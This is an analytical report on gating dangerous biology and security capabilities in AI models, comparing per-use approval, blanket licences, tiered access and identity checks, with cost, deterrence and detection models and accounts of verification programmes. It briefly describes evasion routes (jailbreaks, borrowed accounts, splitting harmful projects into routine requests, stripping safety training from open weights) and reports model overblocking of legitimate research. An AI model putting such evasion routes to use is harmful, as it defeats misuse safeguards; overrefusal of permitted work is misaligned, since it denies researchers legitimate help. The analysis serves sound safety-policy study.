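# Per-use authorisation and blanket licensing for access to dangerous AI capabilities

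## Four ways to control who may use a dangerous capability

Some AI models can help a skilled person with work that could also cause mass harm, above all in biology and computer security. The companies that own these models give only selected users access to these capabilities. Their access rules differ mainly in how much a single approval covers. Under per-use authorisation, a reviewer must approve each transaction, experiment or project before it goes ahead. Under a blanket licence (also called a general or open licence), one approval covers many uses within stated limits until the licence expires or the issuer withdraws it. Governments have long used both for sensitive exports, dangerous pathogens and controlled drugs. AI companies usually add two other controls. Under tiered access, riskier capabilities require stronger proof of who the user is and why they need them. Know-your-customer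 (KYC) checks verify a customer's identity and legitimacy, and usually include continued monitoring of what the customer does.

### Why a model turns away a virologist

A researcher at a hypothetical university laboratory that develops influenza vaccines asks a public AI model why a vaccine strain grows poorly in culture, and the model declines to help or passes the question to a weaker model. Such refusals are common. In its August 2026 announcement *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained why its public model Fable 5 passed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5. The company acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

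Virology is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Developers fear uplift, the extra ability to carry out a harmful task that a user gains from a model compared with other available tools. Uplift depends heavily on the user. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that a lone actor gains mostly information and troubleshooting help but still lacks the practical skill to do the work. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to act on the same information. State programmes probably gain less in relative terms because they start from a high base, though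 a modest gain may matter more in their hands.

Little of this shows in the text of a request. The vaccine researcher and an attacker can type the same question, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) concludes that model owners should ask whether they trust the user, since no current software can reliably tell whether a new biological design is dangerous. That seems right, but a scientific career is weak evidence of good intent. CBS News reports in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that Anthropic has blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

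### How a hosted model is gated

A hosted model runs on servers that belong to its owner or a partner, so the owner can monitor how people use it and withdraw access. Developers first train the model to refuse harmful requests, then add blocking classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers as they occur and stop those that look dangerous. Anthropic builds such a classifier by writing rules that separate permitted from restricted biology, producing training examples from those rules, and training a smaller AI system on the examples.

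Whoever sets the boundary chooses which errors to accept. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a block on almost all biology queries, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very probably harmless. A retrained classifier later cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. This helped patients, students and clinicians, but not the vaccine researcher, because Anthropic kept the block on dual-use professional work.

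The researcher needs an account-level permission. The owner approves an account, or one group of users within it, and relaxes the classifiers for that account alone. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) gives university virologists as an example of people a developer might approve this way. The underlying model need not change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, which the public gets as Fable, with strict safeguards, and vetted users get as Mythos, with looser safeguards for their field. A newer version, Mythos 5.2, is also open only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

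*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sketches two ways to limit a dual-use capability to approved users. In the first, everyone uses the same strong model, and a request for the capability triggers a check on whether the user has passed review. In the second, the developer keeps two models, one of them without the dangerous capability, and gives users who have passed review a separate secure connection to the full version. The single-model design lets far more people use the strong model for everything else, but if the detector misses a dangerous request, the permission check never runs. The two-model design avoids that weakness only if developers can remove the capability, and researchers still dispute whether they can.

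Some uses stay blocked even for verified users. In guidance from July 2026, Anthropic listed ransomware development and mass data theft as prohibited uses that its verification programme would not unlock. It treated the exploitation of software vulnerabilities as high-risk dual-use work that the programme might unlock. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for testing which biology requests a model refuses, recommends a similar division, in which models would refuse some content to nearly everyone, offer some to verified scientists under institutional oversight, and leave the rest open.

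Owners can also use offline monitoring, which means analysing stored usage after the event for patterns across many requests. It cannot stop the first harmful answer, but it can detect a harmful project that no single request would reveal.

A blocking classifier is, in effect, already a per-use check, since it passes or stops every request in moments with no person involved. The main choice for a company that hosts a model is therefore what people must approve and how often, rather than whether to check each use.

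### What each control approves

The unit of approval is what a decision covers: a person, an organisation, a project or a single transaction. This choice largely determines the rest of a control's design.

| Control | Unit of approval | Moment of decision | Duration | Scope | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-use authorisation | One transaction, experiment or project | Before each use | Until that use ends | The work in the application | A reviewer at the model's owner, a research institution or a government office |
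| Tiered access | Usually a person or organisation; sometimes a project at the top | On entry, and at each move up | While the user meets the tier's conditions | The capabilities open at that tier | The model's owner, or a regulator that sets the tiers |
| KYC check | A person or organisation | On entry, with later reviews | While the account stays open | Identity and legitimacy, then conduct | The model's owner, often with an institution that vouches for the user |
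| Blanket licence | A person or organisation, for a class of uses | Once, before the first use | Until expiry or withdrawal | Every use within the stated limits | The model's owner or a government office |

Under per-use authorisation, the vaccine laboratory describes its planned study and waits for approval. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compares this statement of intended use to the protocols that researchers on dual-use projects already submit to institutional review bodies. A reviewer might read the grant documents, confirm that the university supports the project, and call a colleague who knows the plans. If the reviewer approves, the researcher can ask the model about that study but must apply again to study another strain. Anthropic has offered something similar in its grants for rare-disease research, where projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers may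 qualify for exemptions.

"Per use" can mean very different amounts of activity, though. Approval for a single project can cover thousands of requests over several years, which makes it hard to distinguish from a narrow blanket licence. Real schemes are therefore best compared by how much activity they allow between one human decision and the next, whatever they are called.

With a blanket licence, the laboratory applies once, perhaps for a year of vaccine research on a list of named viruses, and its members then use the model as they see fit. Nobody reviews individual studies in advance, so control depends on the licence's stated limits and the issuer's ability to notice a breach. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* comes close to this in computer security. An approved organisation can carry out many tasks under one approval, which Anthropic may narrow or withdraw at any time if it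 sees activity that breaks its policies. Approval for work on an organisation's own systems does not extend to its customers, and each service or product it offers them needs a separate approval.

Tiered access matches the checks on users to the risk of the capability. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts biological tools into four levels of risk and sets checks for each. The lowest level requires none. The second requires a working email address or telephone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. At the third, the person in charge of access might hold a video call or inspect government identification, and would look for publications or other signs that the applicant belongs to the scientific community. The fourth adds evidence of a specific project that requires the tool. Our virologist, who has a university address and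 a list of papers, would pass most of these checks easily. An equally honest scientist at a new or poorly funded institute might not, and several of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for that reason.

A KYC check establishes that the vaccine researcher exists, works where she says she works, and is not on a sanctions list, but it does not approve any experiment. In Feldman and colleagues' scheme, she applies once through her university, which vouches for her and risks its own standing if she misuses the tool. The host then monitors whether her use matches the purpose she declared. Designs that resemble influenza proteins would raise a flag, but a reviewer would see that she develops influenza vaccines and let her continue. The same designs from someone who had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes would prompt a closer look. A person, not the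 software, decides whether to suspend an account.

These controls are more often combined in one system than used as alternatives. KYC can be the entry check for a blanket licence, since the issuer needs to know who holds it. The licence can then cover the lower tiers of capability, with project approval required for the top tier. For the vaccine laboratory, that might mean that a university vouches for its staff, a yearly licence covers routine work on influenza, and any study of the most dangerous pathogens needs a separate application. *BioTIER* is compatible with this approach, because its categories would let an owner keep restrictions on high-consequence "select agents" (pathogens and toxins that US law controls most tightly) even for verified researchers.

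More than one decision-maker can also review access, since each knows different things. A university can judge whether a researcher's project makes sense, but it cannot see what she types into the model. The host sees every request but knows little about her laboratory. A government may know things about an applicant that neither the university nor the host knows. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier of its cyber programme together with the US government.

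### Why these controls need a hosted model

All of this assumes that the owner still controls the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. Once someone has done so, the developer can no longer monitor use, revoke access or repair a safeguard on that copy. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200 of computing. A licence agreement can forbid a laboratory to share its copy, but the developer has no technical means of preventing it.

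For a tool at the highest level of risk, Carter and Butchello would let a scientist with a legitimate reason use the hosted version, but a scientist who wanted the full model would have to show a specific project that requires it. One level down, the hosted version would be open to any identifiable, legitimate user. They also point out that withholding the weights may not be enough if a developer publishes the code and training data, since a competent group with enough computing power could train an equivalent model.

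Researchers still have good reasons to want the weights, which let them reproduce results, adapt a model to their own data, and keep that data private. But hosting can widen access, because a small laboratory may lack the computers or expertise to run a downloaded model. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that assessed 57 leading biological tools in detail and found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were already fully open-source. No form of user approval can restrict the copies already in circulation.

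### Licences for users and licences for developers

The laboratory's licence would determine whether it may use an existing capability, whereas a developer's licence would determine whether a company may train or release the model at all. Both are called "AI licensing", so they are easy to confuse, but each needs its own supporting argument.

Developer licensing gained prominence in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models. Critics answered that licences would protect large firms from competition. Governments chose lighter rules. A US executive order that year required developers to report training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In September 2026, Toh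 and Jain still found that regulation of this kind, like the companies' own safety frameworks, set out what developers should do as capability rises but did little to settle who may use the resulting models.

### Throughput, auditability and evasion

Three measures make it possible to compare controls as different as a classifier and a government permit.

Throughput is how many legitimate requests a control can handle, and how fast. For the vaccine laboratory, it is the time between having a question and getting an answer. Anthropic aims to decide applications for the lowest tier of its cyber programme in two days and for the middle tier in two weeks. Such delays are tolerable once a year, but much less so before every experiment. Wrongful refusals also reduce throughput, even when they are quick, because the virologist's legitimate request goes unmet.

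Auditability is how well someone can later establish who used a capability, for what, and with whose approval. The host's logs can show which account sent a request, but not who was at the keyboard if ten people share a login. Feldman and colleagues argue that monitoring without verified identities cannot support attribution. Per-use authorisation makes auditing easier because every approval comes with a stated purpose and a named approver, whereas under a blanket licence an investigator has to reconstruct the purpose from the usage. Auditability also depends on who keeps the records. Anthropic plans to let business customers store their own usage data and, by default, carry out any human review themselves, which protects their privacy but makes an outside investigator more dependent on their cooperation.

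Evasion means either obtaining a capability without the required approval or using an approval outside its limits. An outsider might invent a laboratory, borrow a colleague's account, or find a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards). An approved virologist might drift from the project she described. A user can also divide a harmful project into routine-looking questions, so a check on each request may miss what offline monitoring of the whole account would catch. Some US bank customers did something similar when banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. They broke large sums into smaller ones, and legislators eventually made the splitting itself a crime. Insiders are even harder to stop. Chan and colleagues warn that they can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. A stricter identity check does not stop someone who is entitled to access.

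## What theory predicts about approving users and approving uses

A vaccine laboratory might need a restricted capability twice a year or fifty times in a morning. The model's owner could approve the laboratory once or review every use. Which is better depends first on how often the laboratory needs the capability, and then on how likely misuse is, how much harm it could do, and how well a reviewer can spot it.

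### When one approval is cheaper than many

Let n be the number of uses the laboratory makes in a year. Each review costs r in staff time, and the wait costs the laboratory w. Per-use authorisation then costs n(r + w) a year. Under a blanket licence, the owner pays L a year to vet the laboratory and M to monitor it, however often the laboratory uses the model. The two controls cost the same when

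n* = (L + M) / (r + w)

and beyond that number of uses the licence is cheaper. Take some purely illustrative figures. If vetting and monitoring together cost $2,000 and each reviewed use costs $40, the break-even point is 50 uses a year. At 500 uses, per-use control costs $20,000 and the licence still costs $2,000.

Whether per-use approval costs less than a licence depends on what counts as a use. If a reviewer approves whole projects at $400 each and the laboratory runs two a year, approval costs $800 a year, less than half the price of the licence. If someone had to approve every request to the model, the laboratory could pass the break-even point in one morning.

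Legal scholars have studied the same choice in government permits. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, distinguish general permits, under which an activity is "permitted until prohibited", from specific permits, under which it is "prohibited until permitted". An agency does most of the assessment for a general permit before anyone uses it, whereas specific permits require a new assessment for each applicant. Biber and Ruhl favour general permits partly because paperwork is a fixed cost that burdens small businesses most.

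That argument partly reverses for dangerous AI capabilities, because a blanket licence for them needs vetting, whereas Biber and Ruhl's general permits often need little or no application. For a laboratory with 20 uses a year, the licence would cost $100 per use and per-use review would cost $40. An owner could offer both and let laboratories choose, but an attacker would then choose whichever route was easier to get through by deception.

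### Adding the chance of misuse

So far every user is honest. Now let p be the chance that a licence holder is malicious, and H the harm if the misuse gets through. Write qL for the chance that misuse passes the controls of the blanket licence, and qU for the chance that it passes per-use control. Moving from the licence to per-use control reduces expected harm by pH(qL − qU), so it pays when

pH(qL − qU) > n(r + w) − (L + M).

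At 500 uses the right-hand side is $18,000. Suppose that one holder in 100,000 is malicious, and that misuse passes the licence's controls 60% of the time and per-use control 20% of the time, a gap of 0.4. Per-use control then pays only if H exceeds $4.5 billion. The threshold moves a long way with the inputs, as these illustrative values show (the gap stays at 0.4 throughout):

| Uses a year | Extra cost of per-use control | Threshold for H if 1 holder in 1,000 is malicious | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
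|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000 | $5 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| 500 | $18,000 | $45 million | $450 million | $4.5 billion |
| 5,000 | $198,000 | $495 million | $4.95 billion | $49.5 billion |

Nobody knows p for users of AI models. As a rough reference point, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector screening, notes that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. The true share of spies may be higher, since some may have escaped notice, and p may be higher too, since the FBI presumably vets its recruits more closely than an AI company vets its customers. But the FBI figure covers whole careers, and a one-year figure like p would be lower.

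H is the expected harm from an attempt that passes the control, and should include only harm that the model's uplift makes possible. Most attempts to cause a pandemic would presumably fail even with good advice, so an H of $4.5 billion could mean a 0.45% chance that the uplift causes a $1 trillion catastrophe. That does not seem absurd for the most dangerous work in virology, but it seems far too high for routine vaccine research. The formula therefore suggests using different controls for different capabilities, even within one laboratory.

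The formula also leaves out honest requests that a reviewer wrongly refuses. If reviewers refuse 2% of honest requests, and each request is worth $1,000 to the laboratory, every use costs another $20 on average. Break-even falls from 50 uses to about 33, and the threshold for H at 500 uses rises to $7 billion. But if software could do the reviewer's job equally well and cut the cost of a reviewed use to $5, the threshold would fall to $125 million. This is a good reason for hosts to run classifiers on every request while having people review very few.

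The gap between qL and qU strongly affects the results of all these calculations, and it depends on how much the uses differ from one another. If the laboratory's 500 uses are all variations on one influenza study, the five-hundredth review can hardly uncover anything that the first did not. Biber and Ruhl recommend general permits where both the risk and the variation between cases are low, specific permits where both are high, and intermediate designs otherwise. One such design is the notice of intent, where the applicant announces an activity and goes ahead unless the agency steps in. A notice gives the owner a record of the stated purpose and a chance to object, and it removes most of the waiting, but the owner can't stop a use unless someone reads the notice in time.

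### Whether the owner can correct mistakes later

A blanket licence would be more attractive if the owner could give people access, watch what they do, and correct any problems afterwards. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model a regulator that can either block an activity in advance or allow it and possibly undo it later. The activity's effects become clear only once a firm has tried it, and undoing it then has a cost. They prove that, provided the firm would go ahead if allowed, the regulator should block the activity in advance only if its expected effect is negative and the cost of undoing it exceeds a certain threshold.

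An example shows why the second condition matters. An activity would run for two years and is equally likely to gain society $10 million a year or lose it $15 million a year. On average it loses $2.5 million a year, but a regulator who allows it for a year learns which kind it is. If it is good, the second year brings another $10 million, and if it is bad, the regulator stops it at a cost of $k million. In millions of dollars, this plan is worth −2.5 + 5 − k/2 on average, so allowing the activity is better than blocking it if stopping the bad version costs less than $5 million.

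A host can close an account in seconds, but k can still be large, because closing the account does not take back an answer that an attacker has already read, let alone a pathogen that someone has already released. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's result therefore supports blanket licences where the owner could interrupt a harmful project partway, and advance approval where one or two answers might be enough to cause harm. The result also assumes that the regulator learns the truth after the first period, but a host would learn much less from an attacker who works quietly for three years.

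The prospect of later intervention can deter honest people. Ottaviani and Wickelgren call this a chilling effect, and find that a regulator sometimes does best by committing in advance to a lenient later standard, or to no later review. A virologist who fears losing access halfway through a study may stick with a weaker tool. The owner of a dangerous model could hardly promise never to withdraw access, but it could say in advance what would lead it to do so. Firms can also deliberately make an activity harder to undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which made a break-up harder by starting to integrate WhatsApp with its own platform. A laboratory that builds all its work around one model also makes it harder for the owner to withdraw access, whether or not it means to.

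In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) compare prior approval, later withdrawal and liability (the duty to pay for harm) in a model where firms test a product before and after launch. They find that when a good product brings society large benefits that the firm cannot capture, the regulator should relax its standards for approval and withdrawal and drop liability, because the firm would otherwise experiment too little. Vaccine research fits this case well. But in their model a bad product does harm steadily while it is on the market, and the harm stops when the regulator withdraws it, whereas a pandemic would continue after the owner withdrew the licence.

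### Penalties too small for the harm

An owner might instead rely on users' fear of punishment. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) assumes that an offender compares the expected benefit of a crime with what else he could do with his time. An offender who is indifferent to risk considers only the expected penalty, which is the chance of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment. A 10% chance of a $100,000 fine deters him as much as a 1% chance of a $1 million fine. Since catching people costs money and collecting a fine costs little, an authority can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more severely. For AI access, this would favour blanket licences with occasional audits and severe penalties.

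Becker himself limits the argument. The evidence he cites suggests that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his framework, this means that offenders like risk and that the authority should not let the chance of conviction fall close to zero.

Deterrence should still work on the laboratory's ordinary staff. Suppose their licence is worth $50,000 a year to them, monitoring would catch 5% of breaches, and anyone caught would lose a year's access. The expected loss from a breach is $2,500, enough to discourage an unapproved side project worth $1,000. But someone planning mass murder does not care about next year's access, and may expect to die or to have a state's protection. Fines cannot solve this either, because a court would have to fine a person with a 5% chance of being caught $90 billion to make them face the full cost of a $4.5 billion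 harm.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, analyses the same problem for accidents. Each party chooses how much to spend on care, x, which lowers the probability of an accident, a(x). If an accident would do harm h, society wants the party to minimise x + a(x)h. A party who faces only a lawsuit minimises

x + a(x) · s · min(h, y)

instead, where s is the chance that victims sue and y is everything the party owns. Whenever a suit is uncertain or the harm exceeds the party's assets, the party takes too little care. Consider a laboratory with $50 million in assets that could cause $5 billion of harm, with a 50% chance that anyone traces the harm and sues. It expects to pay $25 million, or 0.5% of the damage.

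Prior regulation does not depend on the laboratory's wealth, but the regulator in Shavell's model cannot tell one party's risk from another's, so it sets a single standard to suit the average. That standard leads low-risk parties to take too much care and high-risk parties to take too little. Shavell finds that liability alone is best when it gives full incentives, that combining it with regulation is best when those incentives are somewhat diluted, and that regulation alone is enough when they are badly diluted. Mass harm falls into the last case. For smaller failures, such as a university letting staff share logins, the combination looks sensible, and potential liability would let the owner set somewhat lighter entry requirements.

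In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell lists four things that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay, whether it might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run. The first matters for AI access because the laboratory knows its own plans and the owner knows the model. An extension of Shavell's formal model covers a similar case, in which one part of the risk is known only to the party and another only to the regulator. An owner therefore has reason to ask for a statement of purpose and judge it against its own tests of the model.

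Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* shows that negligence law costs less to run than regulation because courts examine conduct only after harm has occurred, whereas regulators must also check people who never harm anyone. That saving comes from doing nothing until the first harm, and a society cannot safely wait for the first engineered pandemic. Shavell also assumes that harm comes from carelessness, so more care makes people safer, but an attacker may take great care in causing harm.

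### Finding ten harmful requests in a million

If penalties cannot deter the worst users, someone has to recognise them. A host might receive a million requests, ten of them harmful, and screen them with a classifier that is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless requests. The classifier would catch about ten harmful requests and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine.

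People tend to find this surprising because they focus on the test's accuracy and forget how rare its target is, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) applied the idea to computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a small installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could raise a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop paying attention to them.

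Checks on people also produce mostly false alarms when violators are rare. The National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, 20 of them serious security violators, and a lie-detector test more accurate than any in use. If the test were set to catch 16 of the 20, it would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. The proportion of guilty people among those tested mattered more than the test's accuracy. A modestly accurate test would be right about 81% of the people it flagged if half of those tested were guilty, but about 0.4% of them if one in 1,000 was. The council also warned that screening can give an agency a false sense of security and lead it to relax its other precautions.

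Good vetting lowers the share of attackers among licence holders, so an alarm on a vetted account is even more likely to be false than the same alarm on an unvetted one. A reviewer who knows this will be inclined to dismiss it, which an insider could exploit. Yet suspending every flagged virologist would make the licence worthless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. An AI company might similarly investigate an account only after several alarms, provided that the first flagged answer was not dangerous on its own.

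### Queues

Someone has to read those 10,000 false alarms. A team that handles 100 cases a day would need 100 days, even if no other work came in.

Queues also lengthen well before a team reaches its limit. In the simplest textbook model, cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day, and one team handles them in turn, with capacity for an average of μ a day. The mean time from arrival to decision is 1/(μ − λ) days. With a capacity of 100 a day and 80 arrivals, that is a twentieth of a day. At 95 arrivals it is a fifth of a day, four times as long for less than 20% more work. At 99 it is a whole day, and at 100 or more the queue grows without limit. The delay comes from uneven arrivals, because a nearly full team has little spare capacity to clear the backlog after a busy morning. Actual licensing offices often take far longer, partly because they wait for documents or for other agencies,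 which this model ignores.

So w, the cost of waiting, rises with everyone else's requests, although the cost model treated it as fixed. Ten laboratories that each make 500 requests a year send in about 20 per working day. If the owner moves all ten to blanket licences, a team that was receiving 95 requests a day receives 75, and the average time for everyone left in the queue falls by four-fifths. The cost model covers one laboratory at a time and leaves out this benefit, so it understates the case for licensing heavy users once a team is close to capacity. An owner could hire more reviewers instead, but keeping the wait short would mean paying some of them to be idle part of the time.

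### Why a second reviewer may add little

Adding reviewers can reduce mistakes as well as delay, depending on how the owner combines their decisions. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares organisations by how often they reject good projects and accept bad ones. A project needs approval from every reviewer in a hierarchy (approvals in series), but from only one in a polyarchy (approvals in parallel). Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of honest projects and 20% of malicious ones, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

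| Arrangement | Honest projects approved | Malicious projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Two in series, both must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Two in parallel, either may approve | 99% | 36% |
| Committee of three, majority decides | 97% | 10% |

Requiring a second approval blocks four-fifths of the malicious projects that one reviewer would let through, but it also turns away another 9% of all honest projects. If an honest project is worth $10,000 and one project in 100,000 is malicious, the second approval is worthwhile only if a malicious project would do more than about $560 million of harm, even if the extra reviewer is unpaid. The committee blocks more malicious projects and approves more honest ones than a single reviewer does, at three times the cost. Sah and Stiglitz weigh such gains against the cost of evaluation to find the best size for each type of organisation.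 Sah (1991) points out that building a perfectly reliable system from unreliable parts is possible in principle but takes an infinite number of parts, and so an infinite budget.

AI companies can form a polyarchy without intending to. If three of them offer similar models and each independently admits 20% of malicious applicants by mistake, a malicious applicant who tries all three has a 49% chance of being admitted by at least one. One strict company therefore prevents little misuse if the others are lax, unless the companies share information about refusals.

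All these percentages assume that reviewers make independent mistakes, and I would not expect them to. *(A forged letter can fool everyone who reads it.)*

Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of malicious projects, and half of those misses come from forgeries good enough to deceive anyone who reads them. If a second reviewer must also approve each project, the two together miss about 11%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Ten reviewers would still miss 10%. Further reviewers help only if they check different things, for example if one telephones the university and another examines the proposed experiments.

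The same applies to repeated review of one user. Suppose an attacker hides ten harmful requests among the laboratory's 500, and a reviewer has a 5% chance of catching each. Per-use control would catch the attacker 40% of the time if the ten chances were independent, but close to 5% of the time if the reviewer accepts the same cover story each time. Hundreds of reviews may therefore give the owner far fewer independent chances to notice something. In the cost model, this lack of independence narrows the gap between qL and qU. If the gap were 0.04 instead of 0.4, the threshold at 500 uses would rise from $4.5 billion to $45 billion.

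A reviewer who sees one request at a time can miss evidence that builds up across requests. Suppose a user makes twenty requests, each 1.5 times as common in a harmful project as in honest research. The first raises the odds that the user is malicious only from 1 in 100,000 to 1.5 in 100,000. But if each request adds independent evidence, all twenty multiply the odds by about 3,300, to roughly 1 in 30, which would justify a telephone call to the laboratory. The owner can solve this by showing reviewers the account's history, though each review then takes longer and r rises. If it does not, and the people who monitor blanket licences do see whole accounts, qU can exceed qL. The owner would then spend an extra $18,000 a year on the laboratory and let more misuse through.

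## How AI companies admit biologists and security researchers to restricted models

Anthropic began by manually exempting some customers from its biology safeguards in 2025. Its staff could judge each case on its merits, but they could never have served many laboratories this way. Separately, Anthropic vetted scientists who applied for usage credits. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*, researchers could apply for up to $20,000 a month in credits but had to pass a biosecurity review, and Anthropic excluded applicants from countries including China, Russia and Iran.

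By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had standing programmes that researchers could apply to. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP) admits biologists, and its Cyber Verification Program (CVP) admits security specialists. OpenAI admits biologists through Trusted Access for Biology Research, among other routes. None of these three programmes appears to have a person approve individual requests.

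| | LSVP (Anthropic) | Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | CVP (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of approval | Reportedly a team, or one project for high-risk work | An organisation, for the uses in its application | An organisation or, at the lowest tier, an individual |
| Term | Reportedly a year, or six months for high-risk work | None stated | None stated |
| Evidence | No criteria in the launch announcement | Identity, affiliation, research purpose, controls on insiders | Identity or business registration; at higher tiers, proof of security work |
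| What approval opens | Professional biology on Mythos models | Biology on OpenAI's mainline models | Security work on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
| Monitoring and retention | Reportedly offline monitoring, with data kept for 30 days | The customer oversees access and reports misuse within 24 hours | Anthropic keeps data and reviews flags by default |
| Exclusions | Safeguards outside the life sciences stay on | Uses outside the approved application | Destructive acts; work for customers without separate approval |

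### One model under two names

The split between Fable and Mythos dates from June 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

Version 5.1 followed in September and moved the boundary slightly. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, the public can now use Fable to find software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits (working attacks on those vulnerabilities). Fable still passes several kinds of security work to the weaker Opus models, including penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points) and searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs without readable source code. Research and development in the life sciences also goes to Opus.

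Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so the difference between their scores shows roughly how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, though some of that gap may be chance. Fable 5.1 still scored higher than Opus 5 (52.3%), so an ordinary programmer loses fairly little by having only the public version.

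A biologist loses much more, because most of her professional requests go to Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. The difference could be larger for biology alone, because Opus 5 handled any biology task that the safeguards blocked during Fable's test. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, a first step in developing many drugs. Outside laboratories found that nearly half of the designs worked, compared with 10–15% typically in the field.

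Access is restricted because of these same strengths. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic found in its own tests that Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to make biological weapons. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Fable 5. Anthropic judged that the newer model fell short of the next risk level in its safety policy, and kept the restrictions on research biology from Mythos 5.

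### Complaints about blocked work

Users objected as soon as Fable 5 came out. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the model would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Constantin reports that the overblocking became a running joke, and that one observer said Fable 5 still would not explain how babies are made. Some users also complained because harmless requests had set off the safeguards and stopped their sessions in the middle of a task.

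Anthropic acknowledged at launch that its cautious settings would catch harmless requests. It added that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average covers all users, and the rate for biologists could be much higher. If professional biologists accounted for 1% of sessions, the safeguards could interrupt every one of those sessions while the overall rate stayed well under 5%.

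Anthropic's main technical response was to rewrite the rules behind its biology classifier over several weeks. This produced the 85% fall in biology fallbacks, but the virologist still needs approval. The company made a similar change in computer security, and it expects users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interruptions per session than under Fable 5's earlier safeguards.

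In August 2026 Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists and credits of up to $50,000 per project. To get the subscriptions, a principal investigator (the scientist who leads a laboratory) at an academic or nonprofit institution verifies her position once and can then add the researchers in her laboratory. This is a small blanket approval, since one check covers a whole team, but it only lowers the price. The block remained, so biologists and chemists on the plan could use only Opus models for their professional work.

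OpenAI has received, or at least expected, similar complaints. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects. In response, OpenAI offered a less restricted service to selected institutions that already had a contract with it, after reviewing their biosafety and security controls.

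### Anthropic's programme for life scientists

The LSVP is Anthropic's programme for professional biologists, developed with the US government. It had enrolled its first participants by August 2026. In September Anthropic said that members would use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research and development, while all other safeguards stayed in place. Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 then, but Anthropic was working with the government to admit others, including some abroad. Anthropic says life scientists can now also apply through the programme to use the newer Mythos 5.2.

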